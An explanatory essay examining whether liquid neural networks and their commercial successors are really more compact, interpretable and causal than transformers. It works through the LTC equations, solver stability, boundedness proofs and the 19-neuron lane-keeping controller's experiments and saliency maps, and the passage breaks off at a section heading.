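# Are liquid and state-space networks easier to interpret than transformers? The claims and the evidence at scale

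## The three claims and what it would take to show them

Liquid neural networks are a family of small neural networks for data that arrive in sequence, such as video from a car's camera. Ramin Hasani and Mathias Lechner began the work in Vienna around 2015, modeling the networks on the nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They continued it at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) with Alexander Amini and the laboratory's director, Daniela Rus. The worm moves, feeds and learns with 302 neurons, and the group wanted robot controllers on a similar scale. In 2023 the four founded Liquid AI, which now sells language models with billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

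The inventors have claimed that liquid networks are more compact than ordinary deep networks, easier to inspect, and more causal. Hasani has since claimed that the company's language models are also easier to inspect than transformers, the design behind most chatbots. "Interpretable" and "causal" each have several meanings here, and evidence that a network fits one meaning is often no evidence that it fits another.

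### Recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state at step t is hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the current input and f is the same learned function at every step. Everything the network retains about the past must fit in hₜ, which has a fixed length. Two common designs, the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add gates, which are multiplying factors that set how much of the old state is kept. Liquid networks are also recurrent. In a liquid time-constant network (LTC), a differential equation governs each neuron. The neuron's time constant, which is how long it takes to respond to new input and forget old input, changes with the input. A neural circuit policy (NCP) is a small, sparsely wired controller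 made of these neurons, arranged in layers that imitate the worm's nervous system.

A transformer keeps a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) rather than a running summary of this kind. Its central operation, attention, lets each token draw directly on any earlier token. The model computes a match score between the current token and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' information: yₜ = Σ aₜₛvₛ, where vₛ is the information from token s and aₜₛ is its weight. The memory required grows with the length of the text, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of that length.

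A state-space model (SSM) returns to a hidden state but requires its updates to be linear: hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, with output yₜ = Chₜ, where A, B and C are matrices. A computer can combine many linear steps at once, but it generally has to work through a nonlinear recurrence in order. In a 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence on the Edge*, Hasani gave this as the reason the leading alternatives to transformers are linear systems. In Mamba, the best-known SSM family for language, the update rule depends on the current token, so the model can keep one token in its state and let another fade. Liquid networks are related to these models. Rus described the liquid neuron to VentureBeat as a well-behaved state-space model with nonlinearities added at the synapses, the connections between neurons. Many recent language models are hybrids, which combine attention layers with recurrent,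 state-space or convolution layers that need less computation.

### What the inventors have said, and about which system

The claims about size and inspection date from October 2020, when the group published an NCP that kept a car in its lane with 19 control neurons. These neurons took their input from a convolutional network, a standard type of network for extracting features from images. In the announcements from both institutions, IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020) and MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, Hasani said the group could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. He added a remark that, taken at face value, is about size: "Achieving this degree of interpretability is impossible for larger deep learning models." Lechner said the whole system had 75,000 trainable parameters, two orders of magnitude fewer than usual. The explanation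 given for the readability was simplicity, and AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) likewise attributed it to the small number of neurons.

Hasani gave a second reason a few months later in *"Liquid" machine-learning system adapts to changing conditions* (Ackerman, 2021), an article about the LTC from MIT's news office. He said that changing the neuron's equation also helped, because a few "richer" nodes could replace many simple ones. This makes the architecture part of the explanation, but still because it allows a smaller network.

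The causal claim became prominent in October 2021. In *Liquid Neural Networks*, a talk at MIT, Hasani and Rus (2021) presented models that Rus called "much more compact, much more sustainable, and much more explainable" than deep networks. Hasani said that they "can capture the true causal structure of the data". Nine days later, Zewe (2021), in *These neural networks know what they're doing*, reported the same claim for NCPs that steered simulated drones. In that article, Hasani linked causality to explainability, saying that researchers can point out how the networks make decisions because the networks reason causally. That inference is doubtful, because a network can respond to the right feature of a scene through a mechanism nobody can describe.

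Rus has repeated the claims in several places, once in the phrase "compact, interpretable and causal", which MIT News reproduced from Forbes. Rus was most specific with VentureBeat, saying that the researchers can extract a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions that describes how the network decides) from 19 neurons, but "We cannot do that for 100,000 or more." Rus also told Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that the group can prove its networks are causal, in line with mathematical definitions of causality.

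The claim about size changed after Liquid AI was founded. On a panel recorded by Forbes, Hasani said that even very large systems of this type are "always fully understandable". In early 2025, in Info-Tech Research Group's *CEO of Liquid AI Ramin Hasani Says a Worm Is Changing the Future...*, he called the company's models "white box intelligence" and transformers "full blown black boxes". These statements don't strictly contradict the 2020 remark, which may have concerned only conventional large models, but they are hard to reconcile with Rus's account, in which the method fails because of the number of neurons.

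Liquid AI's research summary, *From Liquid Neural Networks to Liquid Foundation Models*, describes liquid networks as "causal and interpretable" and cites two papers for this, from 2021 and 2023, both on small navigation networks. The title links those networks to the commercial liquid foundation models (LFMs). Yet Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that the nonlinear liquid networks still have to run step by step, which limits them to perhaps ten million neurons, and that the LFM2 generation consists mostly of gated convolutions with some attention layers. Findings about LTC neurons therefore do not automatically apply to the LFMs, despite the shared name. The company also does not always claim interpretability as an advantage. In McKinsey's *The case for liquid foundation models*, Hasani argued from cost, control and reliability and did not mention interpretability.

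Outside researchers have mostly praised liquid networks for properties other than interpretability. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover a More Flexible Approach to Machine Learning* (2023), Ken Goldberg of Berkeley called the networks elegant and compact, Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois praised their speed, and Sriram Sankaranarayanan of the University of Colorado praised their stability.

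### More compact than what?

Compactness is the easiest of the claims to measure, but the result depends heavily on which conventional network is used for comparison. In the 2021 talk, Hasani put conventional lane-keeping networks at 5 to 100 million parameters, while VentureBeat gave half a million for a classic network doing the same job. The full liquid system has 75,000 parameters, which makes it smaller by a factor of about seven to more than a thousand.

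Counting neurons makes the gap look even wider. The figure of 19 excludes the convolutional network in front of the controller, and a liquid neuron has more parameters than an ordinary one. Hasani's rule of thumb in The Cognitive Revolution was seven parameters per liquid neuron. A fair test would fix the task and the accuracy, count every parameter in both systems, and shrink the conventional network until it can no longer reach that accuracy. It would also try an LSTM or GRU with about 19 units as the controller, since lane keeping may not need many. The group did swap LSTM and other recurrent controllers into the same pipeline, which is the right kind of comparison for this question.

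### Three meanings of "interpretable"

A network is interpretable, in the sense closest to Hasani's 2020 remark, if a person can state what each unit does. Wang, Xiao and colleagues in the MIT group later turned this into a measurement in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2022). They recorded each neuron's activity while a controller ran and fitted a decision tree that predicted the activity from facts about the world, such as a joint's angle or speed. The tree's branches serve as the description of the neuron. In a simulated running robot, the activity of one NCP neuron followed the phases of the gait, and the activity of another peaked when the robot was about to trip.

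Wang and colleagues preferred networks whose descriptions were short and used few separate concepts, and the NCP did best on most of their measures. In the running task, its descriptions used 2.72 concepts on average, compared with 3.92 to 4.20 for five other designs. The highest average was for another liquid network, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), which replaces the LTC's differential-equation solver with an approximate formula. In a driving task, a GRU's descriptions used slightly fewer concepts than the NCP's. Liquid dynamics alone therefore did not make a controller easy to describe, and the NCP's wiring may have mattered more.

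To establish this kind of interpretability, a researcher should write down what a unit does and then check that the description predicts the unit's activity in situations that weren't used to write it. People also have to be able to use the descriptions together. Nineteen descriptions fit on a page, but Wang and colleagues warned that several neurons can jointly produce one behaviour, which makes even a small network harder to interpret.

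In a weaker sense, a network is interpretable if we can tell which inputs mattered. The usual tool is the saliency map, a picture showing which parts of the input most affected an output, according to some scoring method. Hasani and Rus call these pictures "attention maps", but they are unrelated to attention in a transformer. Reading them takes judgement. In the 2020 announcements Hasani praised the NCP for focusing on the curbside and the horizon, while in the 2021 talk he faulted a convolutional network for focusing on the sides of the road. The two patterns may well differ, but a bright patch near the edge of a lane doesn't show whether the network is using the kerb or the grass behind it. The appropriate test is to alter the highlighted region and see whether the steering changes more than it does after an equal alteration elsewhere. Even a map that passes this test doesn't show what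 the network does with the pixels.

The most demanding sense of interpretability requires an explanation of the mechanism that survives interventions. An intervention changes a value inside the network, for instance by holding one neuron at a fixed level, to see how the output changes. A circuit is a set of internal components that interventions have shown to carry out a particular task. Wang and colleagues found a neuron in the driving NCP that responded in finer detail when the car was to the right of the lane's centre. If that neuron helps steer the car back to the centre, holding it fixed should impair recovery from the right and leave recovery from the left mostly intact. A decision tree fitted to recorded activity cannot establish this, because a neuron may track a quantity closely without influencing the network's output. Anyone who wants to repair a fault or predict behaviour in unrecorded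 conditions needs interpretability in this sense.

### Three meanings of "causal"

Engineers call a system causal if its output at any moment depends only on inputs up to that moment. Part of Hasani's argument in the 2021 talk establishes a property of this sort. If the neuron's equation is smooth and bounded and its time constant stays positive, the equation has exactly one solution, and solving it step by step computes each state from the previous one. A mathematical proof is the right way to show this property, and liquid networks have it. LSTMs, GRUs and transformers that generate text are also causal in this sense, the transformers because their attention excludes later tokens, so the property gives liquid networks no advantage over them.

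The strongest claim is that a network contains a causal model of its environment and can predict what would happen if something there were different. Hasani moved towards this claim by comparing the liquid equation to a dynamic causal model, a system of equations with separate coefficients for the links among its parts, for changes in those links and for outside input. Those coefficients describe how the network's neurons influence one another, which doesn't show that the network models the road or the forest. To show that it does, researchers would have to find hidden-state values that correspond to real objects and distances, then change one thing in the scene and check that the network's internal predictions change as the world does. Rus's statement about proof supports this claim only if the proof includes the environment.

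Most of the experiments address a third question, whether the network acts on the real cue or a coincidental one. Zewe's example is a driving network that keeps its lane by watching roadside bushes, which fails when the bushes end. To test for this, researchers must separate the two cues, preferably in closed loop, where the network's actions determine what it sees next. The group's drone experiments are of this type. Rus told VentureBeat that networks trained on video from summer woods were also tested on autumn and winter scenes, and that only the liquid ones still completed the task. Rus hypothesized that the other networks had relied on the surroundings.

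The same result could have another explanation. Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that liquid networks apply low-pass filtering to their input, which means they smooth out rapid changes. Smoothing would help a controller in rain whether or not it relied on the right cue. Moving or deleting the target while keeping the scenery the same would distinguish the two explanations better than changing the weather.

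### Transparency and disclosure

"Transparent" often has another meaning, which is that a developer has published a model's weights (its trained parameters), architecture and training data. Publishing these lets outsiders inspect the model but doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain it, and a company can understand a model that it keeps private. A Wired report, summarised by MIT News, described a Liquid AI model as potentially "more transparent" than those behind chatbots, but the phrase doesn't make clear which meaning was intended. The test for disclosure is whether an outsider can obtain the weights, the code and an adequate account of the data.

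Hasani's "white box" argument is about a different kind of openness, based on control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots. Control theory has long-established methods for analysing the mathematics from which liquid networks descend. Hasani told Info-Tech Research Group that engineers can therefore pause training, examine each layer as a controller, and trace a hallucination to its root cause. Some of this is well founded. The 2021 talk gave upper and lower bounds on a liquid neuron's state, so an engineer knows in advance that the state cannot grow without limit. But these bounds do not explain why the network steered the car left. The equations of a transformer layer are also public and fairly simple, and both kinds of network are hard to interpret because it is hard to work out what billions of trained values do together. A worked case would support Hasani's claim much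 better than the origin of the equations does. It would identify a specific hallucination and its cause inside the model, then show that changing that cause removes the error and little else.

### The comparison with transformers

The early studies do not include a transformer. In the 2021 talk, Hasani compared the liquid controller with a convolutional network, an LSTM and an older type of continuous-time recurrent network. Wang and colleagues used fully connected networks, GRUs, LSTMs and other continuous-time designs, all with similar numbers of units. These were reasonable comparisons for a small robot controller, and we can use the results to rank liquid networks among these designs, but the results by themselves cannot show that a liquid network is easier to interpret than a transformer.

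A 19-neuron driving controller and a chatbot differ in architecture, in task, and in size by a factor of at least ten thousand. Wang and colleagues wrote that compact networks are "by nature easier to interpret due to a smaller number of neurons", and a transformer with a few dozen units might benefit as much from its small size as an NCP does. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train both kinds of network on the same data, at the same size and to the same accuracy, then apply one method of explanation to both and check the explanations by intervention. They would also have to repeat this at several sizes, because an advantage at 19 neurons could vanish at a billion parameters. It is unclear which side of the comparison the commercial models belong on, since LFM2 contains attention layers.

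## How a liquid neuron works and what can be read from it

A liquid network stores its memory in the states of its neurons, so interpreting one starts with the equation that describes how those states change. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, built that equation from a leaky neuron model and a simple synapse model, both long familiar in neuroscience. They chose this form because it resembles neurons in small animals and dynamic causal models.

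### From the leaky neuron to the LTC equation

Let x be the neuron's state, a single number that corresponds to the voltage of a biological cell. Without input, the state leaks away towards zero:

dx/dt = −x/τ

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and τ is the time constant. After a time τ the state has fallen to about 37% of its starting value, and after 3τ to about 5%.

An older design, the continuous-time recurrent network, adds a learned drive to the leak, so that dx/dt = −x/τ + f, where f depends on the input I and on the states of the connected neurons. The liquid neuron multiplies f by (A − x) instead. A is a learned constant, the level towards which the synapse pulls the neuron, and f is the strength of the pull. The pull weakens as x approaches A. Biological synapses behave in much the same way, because opening channels in a cell's membrane draws its voltage towards a fixed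 level. Putting the pieces together gives the LTC equation:

dx/dt = −x/τ + f(A − x) = −[1/τ + f]x + fA

The bracket now stands where 1/τ stood in the leaky neuron. Its inverse is therefore the neuron's effective time constant, T:

T = 1/(1/τ + f) = τ/(1 + τf)

When f is zero, T equals τ. As f grows, T shrinks, and the neuron both responds and forgets faster.

Because f also appears in the term fA, it affects both the value the neuron's state moves toward and how fast it moves. If f stayed constant, the state would settle at τfA/(1 + τf), so a neuron with one synapse can't respond faster without also settling closer to A. *MTLiquid* (2026), a paper on health monitoring, likewise describes f as controlling both the decay rate and the target.

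### Computing one step

A computer advances the state in steps of length Δt. The simplest method, explicit Euler, multiplies the current rate of change by Δt to get the change in the state. This takes little computation, but it can overshoot badly when the state changes fast. Implicit Euler calculates the rate from the state at the end of the step, which is more stable but usually means solving an equation at every step.

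Hasani and colleagues combined the two in what they call a fused solver. It uses the old state inside f and the new state wherever x appears on its own:

x_new = x + Δt(−[1/τ + f]x_new + fA)

Solving for x_new gives a formula that needs no further search:

x_new = (x + ΔtfA) / (1 + Δt(1/τ + f))

The table gives the result for three values of f, with τ = 1, A = 1, a starting state of x = 0 and a step of 0.1. The last column gives the exact answer for a constant f.

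| f | Effective time constant | Settling level | Explicit Euler | Fused solver | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 3.00 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Raising f from 0.5 to 4 makes the neuron move about six times as far in one step. At f = 30, explicit Euler jumps to 3, then to −3.3, and keeps swinging more widely. The fused solver moves a little too slowly but does not overshoot the target. This stability matters because liquid networks can combine very fast and very slow changes, which force many standard solvers to take a huge number of tiny steps.

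### What the boundedness theorems guarantee

Hasani and colleagues proved two limits on a liquid neuron. The effective time constant satisfies

τ/(1 + τW) ≤ T ≤ τ

where W is the largest value that f can reach. The state satisfies

min(0, A_min) ≤ x ≤ max(0, A_max)

where A_min and A_max are the lowest and highest levels towards which the neuron's synapses pull it. With τ = 1, W = 4 and a single synapse with A = 1, the time constant stays between 0.2 and 1 and the state between 0 and 1.

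In the fused formula, the new state is a weighted average of the old state, the level A and zero, with weights proportional to 1, Δtf and Δt/τ. An average cannot fall outside the range of the values that go into it, so a state that starts in the permitted range stays there, even if the input grows without limit.

The proofs assume that f is never negative, and for f they use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, multiplied by a positive weight. But the same paper gives the hyperbolic tangent, which ranges from −1 to 1, as a possible choice for f. With τ = 2 and f = −0.9, the bracket in the LTC equation equals −0.4, so the leak term becomes a growth term and the state diverges for as long as f stays at −0.9. The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of f as well as on the form of the equation.

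The limit on the time constant also restricts memory, because input can make a liquid neuron forget faster than τ but never more slowly. An LSTM has no such limit, because its forget gate can stay close to 1 and keep nearly all of the old state. Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that LTCs are not the obvious choice for tasks with long-term dependencies, though they attribute this to training signals that fade over many steps.

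A network whose values stay within known limits is not necessarily easy to understand. The outputs of an LSTM's units always lie between −1 and 1, but LSTMs are still not easy to explain. A bounded network can also behave in complicated ways. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, a survey of these models by Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), describes Randall Beer's analysis of small continuous-time recurrent networks with fixed time constants. Networks of just two neurons could settle into a steady state, cycle endlessly, or settle into one of two resting states depending on where they started. Knowing only the neurons' upper and lower limits would not be enough to distinguish these behaviors.

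The limits also don't establish that a robot is safe. *Liquid AI for embodied robotics* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes traceability, the ability to inspect internal states and link them to an action, from interpretability, which requires explaining why the action happened in a way that makes sense to a person. It treats formal verification as a further task, which involves checking whether specified starting conditions or disturbances could break a defined safety rule. The boundedness theorems resemble formal verification, but they concern the neuron's state rather than the car's position, so a steering neuron can stay within its limits while the car leaves the road.

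### Replacing the solver with a formula

Liquid networks are slow to run with a general-purpose solver. In Hasani and colleagues' tests with random weights, an adaptive solver took 7 to 81 steps per input for an LTC, depending on the choice of f, and 4 or 5 for a continuous-time recurrent network. *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the CfC, which came from an attempt to replace the solver with a formula that gives the state at any time t directly.

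They started with the smallest case: one neuron with one input and no connection to itself. Here f depends only on the input, so the equation is linear in x and standard methods apply. To simplify the solution, they added 1/τ to the term containing A, which changed the equation to dx/dt = −[1/τ + f]x + [1/τ + f]A. Its solution is

x(t) = (x₀ − A)·exp(−t/τ − ∫f ds) + A

where x₀ is the starting state and the integral adds up f from time 0 to time t.

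With this change, the neuron always moves toward A, and the input controls only how fast. With f = 0.5 in the worked example, the original neuron settles at 0.33 and the altered one at 1. Hasani and colleagues acknowledged that the change might seem profound but said their numerical experiments suggested the effect was marginal. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026), which builds the LTC's gate into an attention layer, makes the same assumption.

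The integral was the remaining obstacle, because the input can vary in any way over time. The group replaced exp(−∫f ds) with exp(−f(I)t)·f(−I), which needs only the current input I. They proved that this adds an error of at most |x₀ − A|·exp(−t/τ). The bound shrinks as t grows but is loose for short steps. With τ = 1 and t = 0.1, it allows an error of about 90% of the distance between x₀ and A. It also covers only the error relative to the altered equation, not the error introduced by adding 1/τ.

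A test on the 19-neuron driving controller, which has 253 synapses, gives better evidence that the approximation works in practice. The group ran the formula on recordings from the car, using the controller's trained parameters. The output neuron matched the solver's with a mean squared error of 0.006, or a typical gap of about 0.08. The test covers only one network doing one task, and Razzaq and colleagues warn that the error of closed-form approximations grows as the dynamics become more nonlinear.

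According to MIT EECS's announcement of the work, *Solving brain dynamics gives rise to flexible machine-learning models*, the neuron's equation had gone without a known solution since it was introduced in 1907. The group proved a narrower result, an approximation for one altered neuron with one input. Razzaq and colleagues credit Cantini and colleagues with a later exact closed form for LTC networks.

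The CfC that researchers actually train is further still from the LTC equation. The exponential drove the state to A so quickly that training became difficult, so Hasani and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid σ. They also replaced the constants with trained networks, g and h:

x(t) = σ(−ft)·g + [1 − σ(−ft)]·h

The networks f, g and h all take the current state and input as inputs, and they share their first few layers. The sigmoid gate blends g with h. If f is positive, the blend shifts towards h as t increases, and it shifts faster when f is larger.

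These changes improved accuracy in a test on predicting the motion of a simulated walking robot. The variant closest to the derived formula had an error of 0.948, compared with 0.662 for the LTC and 0.643 for the full CfC, which also trained about ten times faster than the LTC. The full CfC's accuracy on this task therefore seems to come more from the added networks than from imitating the LTC faithfully. But the variant closest to the formula beat the full CfC at recognising human activities.

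The changes also limit what an engineer can read, because the CfC has no explicit τ or A. When observations arrive at irregular times, t is real elapsed time, but when timing doesn't matter, the designer chooses the range of t, so the gate's speed has no physical unit. This may be partly why Wang and colleagues needed more concepts to describe CfC neurons than NCP neurons in their running task.

### Reading a neuron's activity and time constant

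An LTC gives an engineer more to look at than an ordinary network does. The engineer can record each neuron's activity x, calculate its effective time constant at every moment, and plot either against something observable, such as the steering angle. The synapses are fairly readable too. In the driving controller, each one has a threshold, a steepness and its own level A, whereas a weight in an ordinary network gives only a sign and a strength. An engineer might find, for example, that one neuron rising above 0.4 pulls another towards −1.

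In their 2021 talk, Hasani and Rus presented a plot from a liquid network that Hasani had trained to drive from camera images. It showed one neuron's inverse time constant against the car's steering angle, with left and right turns in different colours. The time constant varied with the steering, although nobody had built that link into the network. Hasani contrasted this with a network with fixed time constants, and called the learned link an advantage of liquid networks.

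The inverse of the effective time constant is 1/τ + f, so the plot's horizontal axis is f shifted by a constant. The plot therefore shows that the total strength of this neuron's synaptic input follows the steering angle. This finding is real but less surprising than it sounds, because we might expect the same of at least one neuron in any network that steers well. A network with fixed time constants cannot produce such a plot, however well it drives, because its 1/τ never changes.

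An LSTM would make a fairer comparison. Razzaq and colleagues point out that its forget gate works as an adaptive time constant. A gate value of 0.5 corresponds to a time constant of two steps, and 0.9 to ten. An engineer could also plot this time constant, or Mamba's input-dependent step size, against the steering angle.

The plot also doesn't show whether the changing time constant helps the car steer. One direct test would be to hold the bracket [1/τ + f] in the LTC equation at its average value, let fA vary as before, and see whether the steering gets worse. Liu and colleagues call for experiments that disable time constants and gates, and for comparisons with well-matched conventional networks. They also note that a poor initial choice of time constants can leave a network sluggish or overreactive, so the values in a trained network may partly reflect their initial values.

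Even an accurate time constant doesn't identify the synapse responsible for it. Suppose τ = 1 and a neuron has one synapse that pulls it towards 1 and another that pulls it towards −1. If f = 4 at either synapse and zero at the other, the time constant is 0.2, but the neuron settles at 0.8 or −0.8 depending on which synapse is active. Recording the neuron's activity as well would show which synapse is active in this example. But the driving controller averages about 13 synapses per neuron, and many combinations of pulls can produce the same activity and time constant.

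The effect of a synapse also depends on the state of the neuron that receives it. The pull is f(A − x), so a synapse with A = 1 pulls 19 times harder on a neuron at −0.9 than on one at 0.9 when f is the same. The synapse's parameters alone are therefore not enough to predict its effect at a particular moment.

The hardest part to read is f, a learned nonlinear function of the outside input and all the connected neurons. To explain why f rose just before a left turn, an engineer has to examine the neurons that feed into it. The states of those neurons depend on their own values of f a moment earlier, and so on back through the network. The sparse NCP wiring keeps this search manageable, whereas a fully connected network of 1,000 liquid neurons would have a million recurrent connections. In the general definition of an LTC, f can be a neural network with several layers, which may have no short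 description. The driving controller's inputs are also hard to interpret, because they are features from a convolutional network and nobody has specified what they mean.

Hasani argues that a few "richer" neurons can replace many simple ones, but a neuron that does more takes longer to describe. Hasani and colleagues measured this richness by feeding a circular signal into networks with random weights and tracing the path of their activity along its two main directions of variation. LTCs produced longer and more complex paths than the other continuous-time designs in most settings. On seven prediction tasks with trained networks, the LTC performed best on four, while an LSTM did better at recognising handwritten digits presented as a sequence. Those results compare accuracy and do not show how many ordinary neurons one liquid neuron can replace.

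## Inspecting the 19-neuron driving controller

Most of the evidence that people can interpret a liquid network comes from one lane-keeping controller. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) reported in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* that 19 neurons and 253 synapses were enough to turn 32 features of a camera image into steering commands. The paper grew out of Hasani's dissertation, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), which describes the network, the driving tests and the inspection methods in detail.

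### From camera image to steering command

The system passes a colour image of 200 by 78 pixels from a forward-facing camera through five convolutional layers. Each layer slides small learned filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each point. The last layer has eight filters, and a further step reduces each filter's responses to four numbers, giving 32 features.

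The 32 features form the sensory layer of the NCP. They feed 12 interneurons, which feed 6 command neurons, which feed 1 motor neuron. The 19 neurons after the sensory layer all follow the LTC equation. The camera delivers 30 images a second, and the computer advances the neurons by six small steps for each image. The motor neuron outputs the curvature y of the path that the car should follow. The steering wheel angle is then α = K·arctan(Ly), where K and L depend on the car's steering gear and length.

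The group based the network's layers on the worm's but generated the wiring with a program. The program connected each neuron to a fixed number of randomly chosen neurons in the next layer and randomly made each synapse excitatory or inhibitory. It added synapses wherever a neuron had received none, and it linked some command neurons to one another, which gives the network its recurrent memory. Training then set the strengths of the synapses. The name "command neuron" therefore tells us where a neuron sits in the wiring diagram, but not what it does in the trained controller.

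Hasani compared the NCP with three other networks. One was a purely convolutional network (CNN) that steers from the current image alone. The other two used the same convolutional layers as the NCP but replaced its 19 neurons, one with 64 LSTM units and the other with 64 units of a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), the older design with fixed time constants. The last column of the table gives the squared error on recorded driving.

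| Network | Convolutional parameters | Controller neurons | Controller synapses | Controller parameters | Error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 5,068,900 (whole network) | – | – | – | 4.28 |
| CT-RNN | 79,420 | 64 | 6,112 | 6,273 | 3.43 |
| LSTM | 79,420 | 64 | 24,640 | 24,897 | 3.17 |
| NCP | 79,420 | 19 | 253 | 1,065 | 3.22 |

The NCP system has 80,485 parameters by this count, slightly more than the 75,000 in MIT CSAIL's announcement, and is 63 times smaller than the CNN. The 19 neurons account for only 1.3% of those parameters. Hasani said that the group could identify the role of every cell, but they had examined only these 19 neurons cell by cell. They used saliency maps for the convolutional layers, which contain almost all the other parameters.

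Press coverage exaggerated the controller's sparsity. Synced's *MIT, TU Wien & IST Austria Brain-Based AI Self-Drives* (2020) called it 970 times sparser than the LSTM and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN, but the synapse counts in the table give ratios of about 97 and 24.

### Recorded driving and a real car

For the test on recordings, the group collected about five hours of driving around Boston in dry, wet and snowy weather and removed lane changes, crossings and congestion. They split the data into ten parts and tested each network on every part after training it on the other nine. The LSTM had the lowest error, but its lead over the NCP was tiny compared with the standard deviation between parts, which was almost 4 for both networks.

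Hasani also tested an ordinary recurrent network, an LSTM with 19 units, which would have about 4,000 parameters. On recorded data it did nearly as well as the NCP, with an error of 3.38 compared with 3.22. Changing the NCP's wiring had a larger effect. Its error rose to about 5.2 when the group connected the same neurons completely at random or connected all of them to one another, although the scores varied widely in these tests too.

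Recorded data can't show what happens after a steering mistake, because the next image is the same whatever the network does. The group therefore let the networks steer a Toyota Prius around a private track at a constant 16 km/h. The track's roads were narrower than public roads and had no lane markings. Networks trained on public roads did not drive well on them, so the group trained new ones on 94 minutes of driving around the track. The test on the car doesn't establish Hasani's conclusion that NCPs can control a vehicle in environments they have not seen before, because the training data came from the same track.

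Each network drove five laps with clean images. In further laps, a computer added random noise to every pixel, with a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The highest level has a standard deviation of 0.55, more than half the range from black to white. Whenever the car left the road, a person steered it back and counted a crash. Hasani charted the crashes and reported that the NCP withstood rising noise significantly better than the other three networks. In two incidents he illustrated at the highest noise level, the LSTM and the CNN drove off the road while the NCP and the CT-RNN stayed on it.

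The LSTM had again done best on recordings, with an error of 3.70 on held-out track data compared with 5.09 for the NCP. Low error on recordings was therefore a poor predictor of driving under noise. Hasani's explanation is that lane keeping needs only a short memory, and that an LSTM, which is built to retain information for longer, can pick up misleading long-term patterns. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate memory length as the cause. Each network drove only two or three laps at each noise level, and the group did not test the 19-unit LSTM in the car.

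### What the saliency maps cover

The group made its saliency maps with VisualBackProp, a method other researchers had developed for self-driving cars. It averages the responses of all the filters in the last convolutional layer into one coarse map. It then enlarges this map to the size of the previous layer, multiplies it point by point by that layer's average, and repeats the process back to the first layer. Because of the multiplication, a region of the image stays bright only if it produced activity in every layer.

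Hasani's maps for the NCP mainly highlighted the road's horizon. The LSTM's maps mostly highlighted the roadsides, but the pattern changed with the lighting. The CT-RNN's maps were inconsistent, and the CNN's highlighted the roadsides but not the road itself. Hasani described these patterns as each network's "learned causal structure."

VisualBackProp maps where the convolutional layers are active, without using the 19 neurons or the steering command. Replacing the trained controller with random numbers would not change the map for any given image, even if the car swerved off the road. The map does not show which of the convolutional layers' 32 features the controller uses, or whether a bright region pushes the steering left or right.

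Adebayo and colleagues proposed a general test for this weakness in 2018. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the saliency map changed. For some popular methods, randomizing the later layers changed the map very little. They also showed that a simple edge detector, with no learning, can produce similar-looking pictures. Kerbs and horizons are among the strongest edges in a picture of a road, so we should be cautious about a map that highlights them, even if it looks sensible. They did not test VisualBackProp, but we can tell from its formula alone that it would fail the test for any layer after the convolutional ones.

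The group can reply that it wanted to compare networks rather than explain single decisions. Hasani wrote that he limited the maps to the convolutional layers, which all the recurrent networks had in common, to see how those layers had developed differently in training. Each system was trained as a whole, so the controller influenced what the layers before it learned. If the same layers focus on the road when trained with one controller and on the verge when trained with another, that is a real finding about the two systems.

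But those systems also differed in how they were trained. The group trained the NCP's convolutional layers with a learning rate of 0.000025 and those of the other networks with 0.0005, which is 20 times higher. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The NCP also trained for 55 passes through the data before the chosen stopping point, compared with 12 for the LSTM. Some of the contrast between the maps may come from these training differences rather than from the liquid neurons.

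A later experiment partly answers this objection. In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) trained five lane-keeping networks with the same learning-rate schedule. The maps from networks with NCP wiring again concentrated on the road and its edges, while those from fully connected networks also highlighted irrelevant surroundings. This was true for both liquid neurons and older CT-RNN neurons. The effect on the convolutional layers therefore seems real, but it appears to come from the wiring.

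The group also added noise to the images and measured how much the maps changed, using the structural similarity index. This index compares two pictures by brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 if they are identical. Over 200 frames, Hasani found that the NCP's maps stayed closest to their noise-free versions, and Farsang and colleagues found the same for liquid neurons with NCP wiring. Stability is useful in a car, but a map that always highlighted the same irrelevant part of the image would also score 1.

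This result also complicates the explanation of the crash test. The maps depend only on the convolutional layers, so steadier maps mean that the NCP's convolutional layers handled noise better before the signal reached any liquid neurons. In MIT CSAIL's announcement, Lechner called the resistance to noise a direct consequence of the new neuron model and architecture. Researchers could measure how much the 19 neurons contribute by training one set of convolutional layers, freezing it, and attaching each controller to it in turn.

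### Reading the neurons one by one

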